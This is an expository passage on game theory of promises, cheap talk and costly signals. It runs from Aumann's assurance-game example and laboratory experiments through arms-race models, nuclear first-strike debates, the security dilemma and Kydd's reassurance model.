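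Sally can't change her ability, but somebody who says "I will cooperate" can still decide whether to make it true. Farrell and Rabin therefore use two tests for messages about intentions. A message is self-committing if a sender who thinks the receiver believes it would want to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only if it is true.

Suppose Susan wants to have dinner with Roberto and tells him which of several equally good restaurants she is driving to. If she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there, so she wants to go there herself. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want to send him to the wrong place. Her message passes both tests, so Roberto can rely on it.

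In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Row's message "I will cooperate" fails both tests. Even if Row thinks Column believes the message, Row gets more by defecting. Row also wants Column to cooperate whatever Row is planning, because Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff from 0 to 3 if Row cooperates and from 1 to 5 if Row defects.

Even a perfect lie detector would not get two selfish players to cooperate, because Column still does better by defecting when it knows Row's promise is sincere.

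In an assurance game the promise always passes the first test, because R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, is higher than T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. The second test depends on what a defector wants the other player to do. A defector gets T if the other cooperates and P if the other defects. If T is higher than P, even a player who intends to defect wants the other to believe the promise.

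### Aumann's example

The game theorist Robert Aumann published an example in 1990 that passes the first test and fails the second.

| Aumann's game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Compared with defecting, Row gains only 1 point by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 7 by cooperating with a defector. The critical belief is therefore 7/8, meaning that cooperation is rational for Row only if the other player is at least 87.5 percent likely to cooperate.

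Suppose Row promises to cooperate. If Row expects Column to believe this, Row gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Row intends to defect, Row gets 8 when Column cooperates and only 7 when Column defects, so Row would make the same promise either way. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate tells the players nothing about what either will do. This argument changed Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance.

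The conclusion depends on nearly every defector being willing to lie. Suppose Column thinks that half of all senders intend to cooperate and say so, while a fraction x of the others falsely say the same. The share of promises that are sincere is then 1/(1 + x), which is at least 7/8 only when x is at most 1/7. So Column can rationally cooperate after hearing the promise only if at least six out of seven would-be defectors are too honest to make it.

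Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but suspect that talk will do "a good deal" to bring about cooperation in his game. A sender who expects the receiver to believe a promise to cooperate does best by keeping it. Lying helps only a sender who has already decided to defect, and that decision makes little sense for someone who expects to be believed.

Farrell suggested in 1988 that the order of the sender's decisions might matter. If the sender chooses an action first and a message second, Aumann's argument is compelling, because a sender who has already defected can only gain if the receiver cooperates. If the message comes first, the sender may choose an action based on how the receiver will probably respond. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes the dispute as being over whether a self-committing message is enough, as Farrell held, or whether it must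 also be self-signalling, as Aumann held.

Game theory alone can't determine whether a free message will be believed, because two different sets of expectations are both consistent. If everybody expects receivers to ignore promises, senders have no reason to choose their words carefully and receivers have no reason to listen. But senders have a reason to keep their promises if everybody expects receivers to believe them.

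### Testing the dispute

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997; final version 2001) compared two games that differ mainly in whether a defector cares what the other player does. At the University of Manchester, 160 people each played ten rounds, with a different partner every time. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, and each saw the other's announcement before choosing.

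| | Defector indifferent | Defector wants the other to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **T, R, P, S** | 800, 1,000, 800, 0 | 900, 1,000, 700, 0 |
| **Critical belief** | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| **Both cooperated, no messages** | 2% | 5.5% |
| **Both cooperated, with messages** | 70% | 18.5% |
| **Both cooperated after both had promised to** | 93% | 25% |

More than 80 percent of announcements in both games promised cooperation, but the promises helped much less in the second game, which has the same structure as Aumann's game. Messages also did some harm there, because some players believed promises that their partners broke. The share of pairs in which one player cooperated and the other defected rose from 27 to 47 percent.

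Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which a defector prefers the other player to defect, so a promise to cooperate passes both tests. Players kept 18 of 25 agreements to cooperate, but only about half of the announcements were promises to cooperate, and most pairs settled on mutual defection. Mutual defection gave 900 points and mutual cooperation gave 1,000, so perhaps players thought the extra 100 points were too little to justify the risk of cooperating, even though they could make a believable promise.

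Charness (2000) got a very different result for Aumann's game in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. At Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, 252 people each played ten rounds with changing partners. One player in each pair marked a choice on a slip of paper that began "I intend to play", and the other player read it before choosing. Mutual cooperation paid 90, exploiting a cooperator paid 80 and mutual defection paid 70. A lone cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session, so the critical belief ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths.

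| | Promises of cooperation | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **No message** | | 16% |
| **Message, then sender's choice** | 95% | 86% |
| **Sender's choice, then message** | 82% | 38% |

When the message came first, senders nearly always promised to cooperate and nearly always kept their promise, so receivers did best by believing them. The amount a lone cooperator stood to lose made no noticeable difference. Aumann's claim that promises carry no information was false for these players.

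The results also fit Farrell's guess about the order. In the sessions where senders had to choose before writing their message, two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon collapsed into defection, and two stayed mixed. There is only weak statistical evidence that these late messages helped at all. The effect of the order is puzzling in theory, since the receiver sees only the message in both cases. Charness thinks choosing first may draw players' attention to the sender's motive for lying.

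The gap between the two experiments can't be due to the payoffs. When Charness ran two sessions with the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, both players cooperated 84 percent of the time. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may take a written message more seriously than one on a screen, or that students in Barcelona trusted each other more. An earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues counts against the first explanation. In their game, a defector earned the same whatever the other player did, and both players cooperated in 53 percent of later rounds with one-way messages and 90 percent with two-way messages. If two-way messages reduce cooperation, they seem to do so only when senders have a reason to lie.

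Aumann was therefore right that such promises can easily fail, but wrong that they are empty. Whether they work seems to depend on what people in a particular group expect of each other.

### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma

Charness also gave some players the same message slips in a true prisoner's dilemma, with T = 120, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept the promise only seven times. Receivers cooperated after six of the 71 promises, and both players cooperated after only one. Reluctance to break a written promise therefore does not by itself explain why promises worked in the assurance game.

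Promises had more effect in other experiments. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000, a draft of an article published in 2002) compared messages with evidence of past conduct. Groups of 20 at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds of each of three games, with changing partners. Some groups had no information about their partners. In others, one player in each pair sent a message about their intended choice. In the rest, one player in each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round with somebody else.

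| Cooperation | No information | Message | Partner's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| **Stag hunt** | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| **Chicken** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

In this stag hunt a defector got 55 points whatever the other player did, so senders had nothing to gain by lying. Their messages matched their actions 89 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for their previous choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 63 percent for messages and 72 percent for previous choices. Messages are therefore a better guide than past conduct only when people have no motive to lie. In a follow-up, *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich found that giving receivers several signals at once improved outcomes when the signals agreed and worsened them when they conflicted.

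Promises in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma were informative but far from reliable. Senders who promised to cooperate did so 51 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent of those who announced defection. Receivers cooperated with 50 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second. But a receiver who had read a promise could expect about 41 points from cooperating and 61 from defecting. A selfish receiver therefore had no reason to cooperate even after believing the message, as the theory predicts.

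The payoffs may explain some of the difference between Pittsburgh and Barcelona. The K-index, which tends to be higher when cooperation is, was 0.43 in the Pittsburgh game and 0.18 in Barcelona. Farrell and Rabin also suggest that many people in such experiments like to cooperate if the other player does. A promise can matter a great deal to these people because it affects how likely they think the other player is to cooperate.

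The effect tends to fade when people keep meeting new partners. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) offers an explanation based on a simulated population whose members copy those who do well. Players who cooperate only with those who promise to cooperate can protect themselves from open defectors, but not from defectors who make the same promise. When anybody can meet anybody, defection takes over unless payoffs have little influence on whom people copy. If players interact only with their neighbours on a grid, cooperators can form clusters and survive. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) expands the model from four strategies to eight and again finds that free messages do little in a population without neighbourhoods.

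### Fear and talk in an arms race

The players in Aumann's game know each other's payoffs, but rival countries often don't. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström show how much damage even a small doubt about the other side's preferences can do. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every country would prefer that neither did, but would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. A few are committed aggressors, which prefer to arm whatever the other does. Each country knows only its own preferences.

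Here is an invented example of how the fear spreads. Suppose two countries each get 0 if neither arms. If only one arms, it gains 0.1 and the other loses 200. A country that arms must also pay for its weapons. Each country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the other country can't observe it. A country is a committed aggressor if its cost is below 0.1, which is true of one country in a thousand.

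If the other country arms with probability p, arming is better for any country whose cost is below 0.1(1 − p) + 200p. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Committed aggressors will arm, so p is at least 0.001.
2. With p at 0.001, arming is better for every country whose cost is below about 0.3. So p is at least 0.003.
3. Every country can work this out. With p at 0.003, arming is better for every country whose cost is below about 0.7.
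4. The limit roughly doubles with each further step, to 1.5, 3.1, 6.3 and so on. After nine rounds of this reasoning it has passed 100, so every country arms.

A country whose cost is 50 would stay unarmed if the other's chance of arming were below about 25 percent, and its chance of facing a committed aggressor is only 0.1 percent. It still arms because it expects slightly more nervous countries to arm, and they arm because they expect even more nervous ones to do so. Both countries buy weapons that bring them no advantage, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

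The chain works only if there are enough countries at every level of nervousness. If every country except the committed aggressors had a cost above 50, a one-in-a-thousand risk would worry none of them, and they could all stay unarmed. The danger therefore depends less on the aggressors than on how many other countries are almost as ready to arm.

Now let each country send a free message before deciding, which can be either "peaceful" or "hawkish". It would be natural to hope that the aggressors will give themselves away. They won't, because they want the other country unarmed. But the messages can still break the chain. With the numbers above, this is an equilibrium:

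| Cost of arming | Share of countries | Message | What the country does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 2.9** | 2.9% | Peaceful | Arms whatever the reply |
| **2.9 to 6.1** | 3.3% | Hawkish | Arms unless the other is also hawkish |
| **Above 6.1** | 93.9% | Peaceful | Arms only if the other is hawkish |

Fear would otherwise spread through the countries in the middle row. They identify themselves because matching the other country's choice matters a lot to them. For example, a country whose cost is 5 will always match the other country if it sends the hawkish message, and it expects to lose about 4.84. If it sends the peaceful message and stays unarmed in reply to a peaceful message, it risks meeting a concealed aggressor and expects to lose about 5.90. If it sends the peaceful message but arms anyway, it expects to lose about 4.91, because being the only one armed brings so little advantage.

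A country whose cost of arming is 50 should send the peaceful message, because its expected loss is then about 7.4, compared with 48 if it sends the hawkish one. Arming costs it so much that it accepts the small risk of meeting a concealed aggressor.

Two countries that both send the hawkish message can then trust each other and stay unarmed. Committed aggressors do better by sounding peaceful, so each country knows from the other's hawkish message that it isn't facing one.

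Without messages, both countries always arm. With messages, neither arms in about 88 percent of meetings, both arm in about 6 percent, and only one arms in about 5 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that messages can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero if committed aggressors are rare enough. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) contrasts this result with its own model of costly messages.

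This result is fragile. The countries could still ignore all messages and arm as before. For the messages to work, the countries must share an unusual understanding of what they mean, and those with a cost of 5 gain only 0.07 points by being honest. In practice, a government that sounds hawkish may provoke its rival without learning anything useful. In the model, free talk can stop a panic among countries that mostly want peace, but it can't persuade a committed aggressor not to arm.

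### Splitting or stealing a jackpot

The British television programme *Golden Balls* tested promises much more severely than these experiments did. At the end of each episode, two contestants discussed a jackpot face to face, and then each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or "steal".

| | Other splits | Other steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Contestant splits** | Half the jackpot each | Nothing for the contestant, everything for the other |
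| **Contestant steals** | Everything for the contestant, nothing for the other | Nothing for either |

Stealing is only weakly dominant. It earns a contestant more if the other splits, but if the other steals, the contestant gets nothing either way. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who expects defection loses a point by cooperating. "I will split" still fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, because a contestant who is believed can double their winnings by stealing, and one who means to steal also has good reason to say it.

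Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 287 episodes with jackpots averaging over $20,000. Contestants split 53 percent of the time. Against an opponent who splits that often, splitting a $20,000 jackpot rather than stealing it costs a contestant $5,300 on average. Contestants split more often when the jackpot was small by the programme's standards, even if it would have been large for a laboratory experiment.

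These contestants had played earlier rounds together and millions of people might see them cheat, so they were not anonymous strangers. The researchers also found little sign that contestants split more often when their opponent seemed likely to split. This fits poorly with the view that a promise works by persuading people who like to return cooperation. The contestants may have split out of kindness or concern for their reputations, whatever they expected of the other person.

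*Malleable Lies* (2019), a later study of the programme by Uyanga Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, classified contestants' statements as explicit or implicit, and as unconditional or conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'm not a thief" only implies a promise, and "I'll split if you do" adds a condition. Contestants who made explicit, unconditional promises were more likely to split than those whose statements were implicit or conditional. The researchers' explanation is that many people dislike telling an outright lie, so those who plan to steal prefer words that they can later defend as true.

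If that is right, a plain promise is not entirely free, because a liar feels some discomfort in making it. The promise can therefore carry information even though it fails the second test when only money is counted. A contestant can listen for evasions and press for a direct statement. But a selfish contestant who gets a direct statement and believes it learns only that stealing will probably win the whole jackpot.

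One contestant found a way round this. Nick Corrigan, playing for £13,600 against Ibrahim Hussein, said he was going to steal and promised to give Hussein half the money after the show. He repeated this however much Hussein objected. Hussein eventually chose to split. Corrigan had also chosen to split, so each won £6,800. Hussein later told the radio programme *Radiolab* that he had been planning to steal.

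If Corrigan had promised to split, Hussein could have taken everything by stealing. Once Hussein believed that Corrigan would steal, stealing was certain to leave him with nothing, while splitting gave him some chance of a share later. Nobody could make Corrigan keep his promise to share, but even a small chance that he would keep it made splitting the better choice for Hussein.

Hussein did need to be fairly sure that Corrigan would steal. Let r be Hussein's estimate of the chance that Corrigan would really split, and q his estimate of the chance that Corrigan would share the money equally after stealing it. Hussein expects r times the jackpot if he steals, and [r + (1 − r)q]/2 times the jackpot if he splits. Splitting is better if q exceeds r/(1 − r). If Hussein thought there was a 20 percent chance that Corrigan was bluffing, he had to think a later share was at least 25 percent likely.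 This may be why Corrigan was so stubborn, since any sign of softening would have raised r.

The trick depends on the payoffs of this game. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a certain defector gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the defector offered to share their 5 points equally afterwards, the player would have to think the offer at least 40 percent likely to be honest for cooperating to be worthwhile. Corrigan's announcement also shows that a useful message needn't be true. It was self-committing, because someone who expects the other to split earns more by stealing. It wasn't self-signalling, because Corrigan wanted Hussein to believe it even though he was going to split.

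### Judging a stranger

Hussein had to judge Corrigan from a few minutes' conversation. An experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan suggests how reliable such judgements are. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), they had strangers talk in groups of three before playing a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. The players also predicted what each partner would do. After half an hour's conversation, about 74 percent of choices were cooperative. Partners who were expected to cooperate did so about 81 percent of the time, and those who were expected to defect did so about 57 percent of the time, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26 percent.

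The players therefore made many mistakes, including wrongly suspecting many cooperators, but their predictions could still help someone with the right payoffs. Consider a player who would feel guilty about cheating a partner and whose critical belief is one-half. Without a prediction, this player should cooperate with everybody, since 74 percent of people cooperate. With a prediction, the player should cooperate with partners who seem trustworthy and defect against the rest, only about 43 percent of whom cooperate. In Aumann's game, where the critical belief is 87.5 percent, cooperating would be slightly too risky even with a partner who seemed trustworthy.

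A selfish player can use the same skill to find people to exploit. With the standard payoffs, defecting earns about 4.2 points on average against someone who seems trustworthy and about 2.7 against someone who doesn't. Frank argues that honest people can still do well if they can choose their partners, because they can seek each other out and refuse to play with people they distrust. This works only if they can recognise a selfish player who is trying hard to seem honest.

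## Costly signals of goodwill between adversaries

Rival governments that distrust each other can't look for other partners, as strangers can. A government that wants peace can say so, but one planning an attack has reason to say the same. The peaceful government can also support its words with a sacrifice, such as scrapping weapons or withdrawing troops. This can lead to cooperation only if the other government would gain by cooperating in return, so it matters which game they are playing.

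### Greed or fear

John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting meant launching a nuclear attack. Field (2014) sets out the reasoning in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*. A surprise attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to fight back. Attacking is therefore better whatever the enemy plans, because it removes a future threat if the enemy means to hold back and limits the damage if the enemy is about to attack. The game is one-shot because a nuclear war may leave nobody to play again. Von Neumann concluded that the United States should attack immediately. As he neared death in 1957, he told a friend he was certain that there would be a nuclear war and that it would kill everyone.

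Many American officials also wanted to attack first. In 1954 a study group working for the military chiefs suggested provoking a war, and President Eisenhower refused. In 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy considered and rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet missile force, which American intelligence thought had only four working intercontinental missiles.

Field argues that the familiar explanation for this restraint, that the threat of retaliation deterred each side, fails if both sides were rational and selfish. A country whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, so a rational victim would not retaliate, and a rational attacker would know this. In his view, the leaders avoided war because they were not rational and selfish in this sense. They had inhibitions about attacking, and each had reason to fear that the other would take revenge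 even when it was pointless.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a different danger he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. An armed homeowner comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, and neither gains by shooting someone who isn't going to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use a payoff table that can be adapted to either view. It gives the payoffs of one side:

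| | Other side holds back | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1 | −l |
| **Attack** | g | 0 |

Here g is the payoff from a successful surprise attack, and l is the loss from suffering one. The game is von Neumann's prisoner's dilemma if g is above 1 and an assurance game if g is below 1.

Even a small chance of retaliation can bring g below 1. If a surprise attack is worth 1.2 without retaliation and −9 with it, peace is better than attacking a peaceful opponent when the chance of retaliation is above about 2 percent. Carl Kaysen, who drew up the 1961 plan, estimated that it might kill between 5 and 13 million Americans. Leaders with Field's inhibitions would also have preferred peace to a successful attack. Either way, they were playing an assurance game, so their restraint shows that von Neumann was wrong about their payoffs, not that game theory failed.

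This also answers one of Field's objections to Schelling. Schelling later suggested that the custom of not using nuclear weapons was a focal point, a shared expectation that helps players settle on one of several equilibria. Field replies, correctly, that the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. But an assurance game has two, and in one of them both sides hold back.

### The security dilemma

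Fear can lead peaceful states to build weapons as well as to use them. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its safety make other states less safe. A neighbour that sees new tanks can't be sure they are for defence, so it buys tanks too, and the first state takes this as a sign of hostility. Some writers use "security dilemma" for games like the prisoner's dilemma, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve it for assurance games.

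In their table, a state should hold back if the probability that the other will do so is at least l/(1 + l − g). If g is one-half, this threshold is about 67 percent when l is 1 and 95 percent when l is 9. In the second case, a 6 percent chance that the other state is bent on attack makes mutual attack the only equilibrium, even if both states would much rather have peace. Jervis accordingly stressed the balance between offence and defence. Small doubts are enough to cause a conflict where a surprise attack would be a disaster for the victim, while states can take some risks where defence is easy.

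Political scientists disagree about whether peaceful states can escape this trap. Offensive realists argue that a state can never be confident of another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. More optimistic scholars reply that a peaceful state can reveal its intentions through actions that a hostile state would lose too much by taking.

### A sacrifice that an exploiter would not make

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out the optimists' case formally. The central result of Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. An invented example shows why the difference between the types matters. Row is one of two types:

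| Row's type | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| **Exploiter** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A trustworthy player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, and an exploiter has the preferences of the standard prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everybody knows that Column is trustworthy, but Column thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that Row is. Column will defect, because 10 percent is below Column's critical belief of 1/(1 + 3), or one-quarter. Row will then defect too, and both will get 1, even if Row is trustworthy.

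Now suppose Row can visibly destroy something worth 5 points before both players choose, and Column will cooperate only if Row does this. A trustworthy Row gets 7 − 5 = 2 by making the sacrifice and 1 by not making it. An exploiter would get 5 − 5 = 0 by making the sacrifice and then exploiting Column, so it does better by not making the sacrifice and getting 1. Since only a trustworthy Row would make the sacrifice, Column can safely cooperate after seeing it.

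Any sacrifice between 4 and 6 has the same effect. An exploiter will also make a sacrifice smaller than 4, because deceiving Column raises its payoff from 1 to 5. If the sacrifice is larger than 6, even a trustworthy Row will refuse. This range exists only because mutual cooperation is worth more to a trustworthy Row (7) than exploitation is to an exploiter (5). If exploitation were worth 8, an exploiter would make any sacrifice that a trustworthy Row would, and Column would learn nothing.

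Column must also want to return cooperation. If Column had the exploiter's payoffs, Row's giving up 5 points would only show Column that it could safely exploit Row.

Suppose instead that the doubt is mutual, and each player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is trustworthy. If Row alone makes a sacrifice, Row learns nothing about Column. Row's chance of meeting a cooperator is still at most 20 percent, and Row needs 25 percent to cooperate, so even a trustworthy Row will defect, and Column can work this out.

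The players can solve this problem by each making a sacrifice at the same time, then cooperating only if both have done so. A trustworthy player who makes the sacrifice has a 20 percent chance of gaining 6 points, an average gain of 1.2. An exploiter who does so has a 20 percent chance of gaining 4, an average of 0.8. A sacrifice of 1 point is therefore worthwhile only for trustworthy players. This is much smaller than the 5 points in the earlier example because an exploiter is less likely to find somebody to deceive.

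### Giving up the means to exploit

Scrapping the weapons that Row would need for an attack is a commitment because, unlike destroying 5 points' worth of property, it changes what Row can do afterwards. The commitment can work even if it reveals nothing about Row's intentions.

Suppose Row is an exploiter, and scrapping its attack weapons reduces its payoff from exploiting Column from 5 to 2, without changing anything else. Row now gets more from mutual cooperation (3) than from exploitation (2), so the game is an assurance game for Row too. An exploiter would be glad to scrap the weapons if this led to mutual cooperation, because it would get 3 instead of 1. Both types might therefore scrap them, but Column should still be reassured, because it no longer needs to know which type Row is.

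This kind of commitment works only if Column can check that the weapons are gone and that Row can't quickly replace them. It may also leave Row more exposed. If scrapping the weapons lowers Row's payoff for being exploited from 0 to −5, a disarmed exploiter's critical belief rises from one-half to six-sevenths. Cutting weapons that are mainly useful for attack is therefore safer than cutting all weapons equally.

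Arms cuts are often both a signal and a commitment. A state planning an invasion loses more by giving up its tanks than a state with no such plans, so giving them up is some evidence of peaceful intentions. It also makes an invasion harder if the state turns out to want one.

### Starting with lower stakes

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) describes two ways a signal can separate types. Both types may lose the same amount by sending the signal while one expects a larger benefit, as when Row destroyed its property. Or both may expect the same benefit while one loses less by sending it.

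Kydd's own model works in the second way. The players meet twice, and the signal is to cooperate in the first round, where the stakes are usually lower. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the model with these payoffs for the second round:

| Second-round payoff | Trustworthy | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **T, exploiting a cooperator** | 1 | 2 |
| **R, mutual cooperation** | 2 | 1 |
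| **P, mutual defection** | 0 | 0 |
| **S, cooperating with a defector** | −1 | −1 |

The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a weight, α. If α is 0.2, for example, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second.

Suppose each player thinks the other is trustworthy with probability t. Trustworthy players cooperate in the first round, and in the second they cooperate only with someone who cooperated in the first. Cooperating in the first round then has the same average benefit, 2t, for trustworthy players and exploiters. If the other player is trustworthy, both types gain 2 in the second round, a trustworthy player from mutual cooperation and an exploiter from betrayal.

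An exploiter loses α by cooperating in the first round, whatever the other player does. A trustworthy player loses α if the other defects but gains α if the other cooperates, which happens with probability t, so the average loss is only α(1 − 2t). Cooperating in the first round separates the types if α is above 2t, so that exploiters won't do it, and α(1 − 2t) is below 2t, so that trustworthy players will.

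| Chance that the other is trustworthy | Lowest first-round stakes | Highest first-round stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **1 in 5** | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| **1 in 3** | 0.67 | 2.00 |

There is a suitable range for any t above zero. Kydd therefore concluded that two peaceful states can always reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. Critics call the difficulty of finding the right stakes a Goldilocks problem. When t is 1 in 10, the first round has to matter between 20 and 25 percent as much as the second, and no government can measure stakes that precisely. The players must also expect the signal to work, because everybody defecting in both rounds is another equilibrium.

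Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer repeatedly paired them at random and told each player their own type but not their partner's. In the second round, trustworthy players earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a cooperator; for exploiters, these two payoffs were swapped. Mutual defection paid $0.33, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. The chance that a player was trustworthy was one-third, one-half or two-thirds, and α ranged from 0.2 to 2.

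Higher stakes made the signal more reliable. Trustworthy players accounted for fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the stakes parameter α was 0.2, but nearly 85 percent when it was 2. However, trustworthy players were less willing to send the signal at high stakes, so second-round cooperation between two of them was most common at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

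However, trustworthy pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. They should have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 percent. Even when two-thirds of players were trustworthy, the rate never rose above 54 percent. When only one-third were, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes.

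Some players gave up money by being so cautious. With two-thirds of players trustworthy and α at 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 from cooperating in the first round and $0.65 from defecting. Across the situations where cooperating had the higher expected payoff, trustworthy players still defected 43 percent of the time. Those who defected were slower to trust a partner who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may be right about how some people think. Fear of losing money may explain part of the caution, and experienced diplomats may behave differently from students.

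### Signals that people misread

The players in this experiment always saw what their partners had done, but governments often don't. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust, which is doubt about what an adversary wants or can do, from misperception, which is an error about what the adversary did. A costly signal is a remedy for mistrust, but misperception can make it fail. In the example with the 5-point sacrifice, a trustworthy Row should make the sacrifice only if the chance that Column will overlook it and defect is below one in seven.

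They add a third problem, misunderstanding, which arises when one side doesn't know what the other has seen or how the other interpreted it. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw a serious escalation. A government that doesn't realise it has alarmed its rival will take the rival's response as unprovoked hostility. Similarly, a government that doesn't realise its concession has gone unnoticed may think the other side has rejected it.

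Kydd's one-shot analysis suggested that conflicts between two peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when the parties meet repeatedly, such conflicts can remain quite likely even as the chance of misperception approaches zero.

In a model by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, members of two groups meet in each period, and each remembers only what the last opponent seemed to do. Normal groups prefer peace if they feel safe, and bad groups always fight. An error can start a conflict between two normal groups, and only another error can end it, such as mistaking an attack for restraint. When errors are rarer, fewer conflicts start, but each one lasts longer.

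In this model, one side can send a private message of reassurance before both sides choose their actions. If the message is free, bad groups send it too, because they gain when the other side lowers its guard. The receiver then learns nothing from it, unlike in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, where both countries sent free messages and the most nervous ones had a reason to identify themselves. If the message costs too much, nobody sends it. At intermediate costs, normal groups sometimes send it after an alarming experience, and fewer conflicts begin.

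The costly message is still not fully reliable, because bad groups send it just often enough to leave the receiver indifferent between peace and conflict. If g is one-half and l is 1, the receiver has to be two-thirds sure that the sender is peaceful, so one costly message in three comes from a bad group.

If the public learns the outcome of a message, later generations may trust each other permanently after a success or distrust each other permanently after a failure. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless a success is likely to win public support. Their advice comes from a theoretical model that allows both outcomes, and they do not estimate which is more likely.

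### When exploiters copy the signal

A signal that wins cooperation is worth copying. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates this with 1,800 players and 100 signals, each of which reduces the sender's payoff by up to half a point. Each player tends to send certain signals and has a rule for which signals to answer with cooperation. Players with higher payoffs leave more descendants, who inherit both the tendency and the rule with occasional random changes.

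With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, some cooperation survived, but the most common outcome was one player exploiting the other. Signals spread when they attracted cooperation, then exploiters took advantage of them and the population moved on to other signals. When the researchers swapped the top two payoffs to make an assurance game, so that mutual cooperation earned 5 and exploiting a cooperator earned 3, nearly everybody cooperated and the population settled on a few low-cost signals.

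In this simulation, every player lost the same half point for sending a signal, which is a small loss for a chance to get 5 points instead of 1. The deduction therefore could not separate honest players from exploiters. A larger deduction would not have given receivers in the prisoner's dilemma a reason to cooperate either. In the assurance game, the deduction didn't need to be large, because the signal mainly helped players who already wanted to cooperate coordinate with each other.

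### Osgood's plan and Gorbachev's cuts

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States try to end the arms race by making a series of small concessions without waiting for an agreement. It would announce each one in advance, carry it out on schedule whatever the Soviet Union did, and invite the Soviets to do something similar. Throughout, it would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. If the Soviets responded well, the United States would make larger concessions. If they took advantage, it would resist firmly but without escalating.

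Much of this fits the theory. Keeping the means to retaliate limits what the United States would lose if the Soviets exploited a concession. Starting small also makes sense when trust is low. But Osgood's concessions are one-sided at first, and in the example where both players were in doubt, a sacrifice by only one of them achieved nothing. The invitation to respond is essential because the first government also needs evidence about the second.

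Supporters of Osgood's plan often point to June 1963, when Kennedy announced that the United States would not resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The episode is encouraging but weak evidence for the plan. The three countries had been negotiating for years, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, and the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so it gave up little by pausing.

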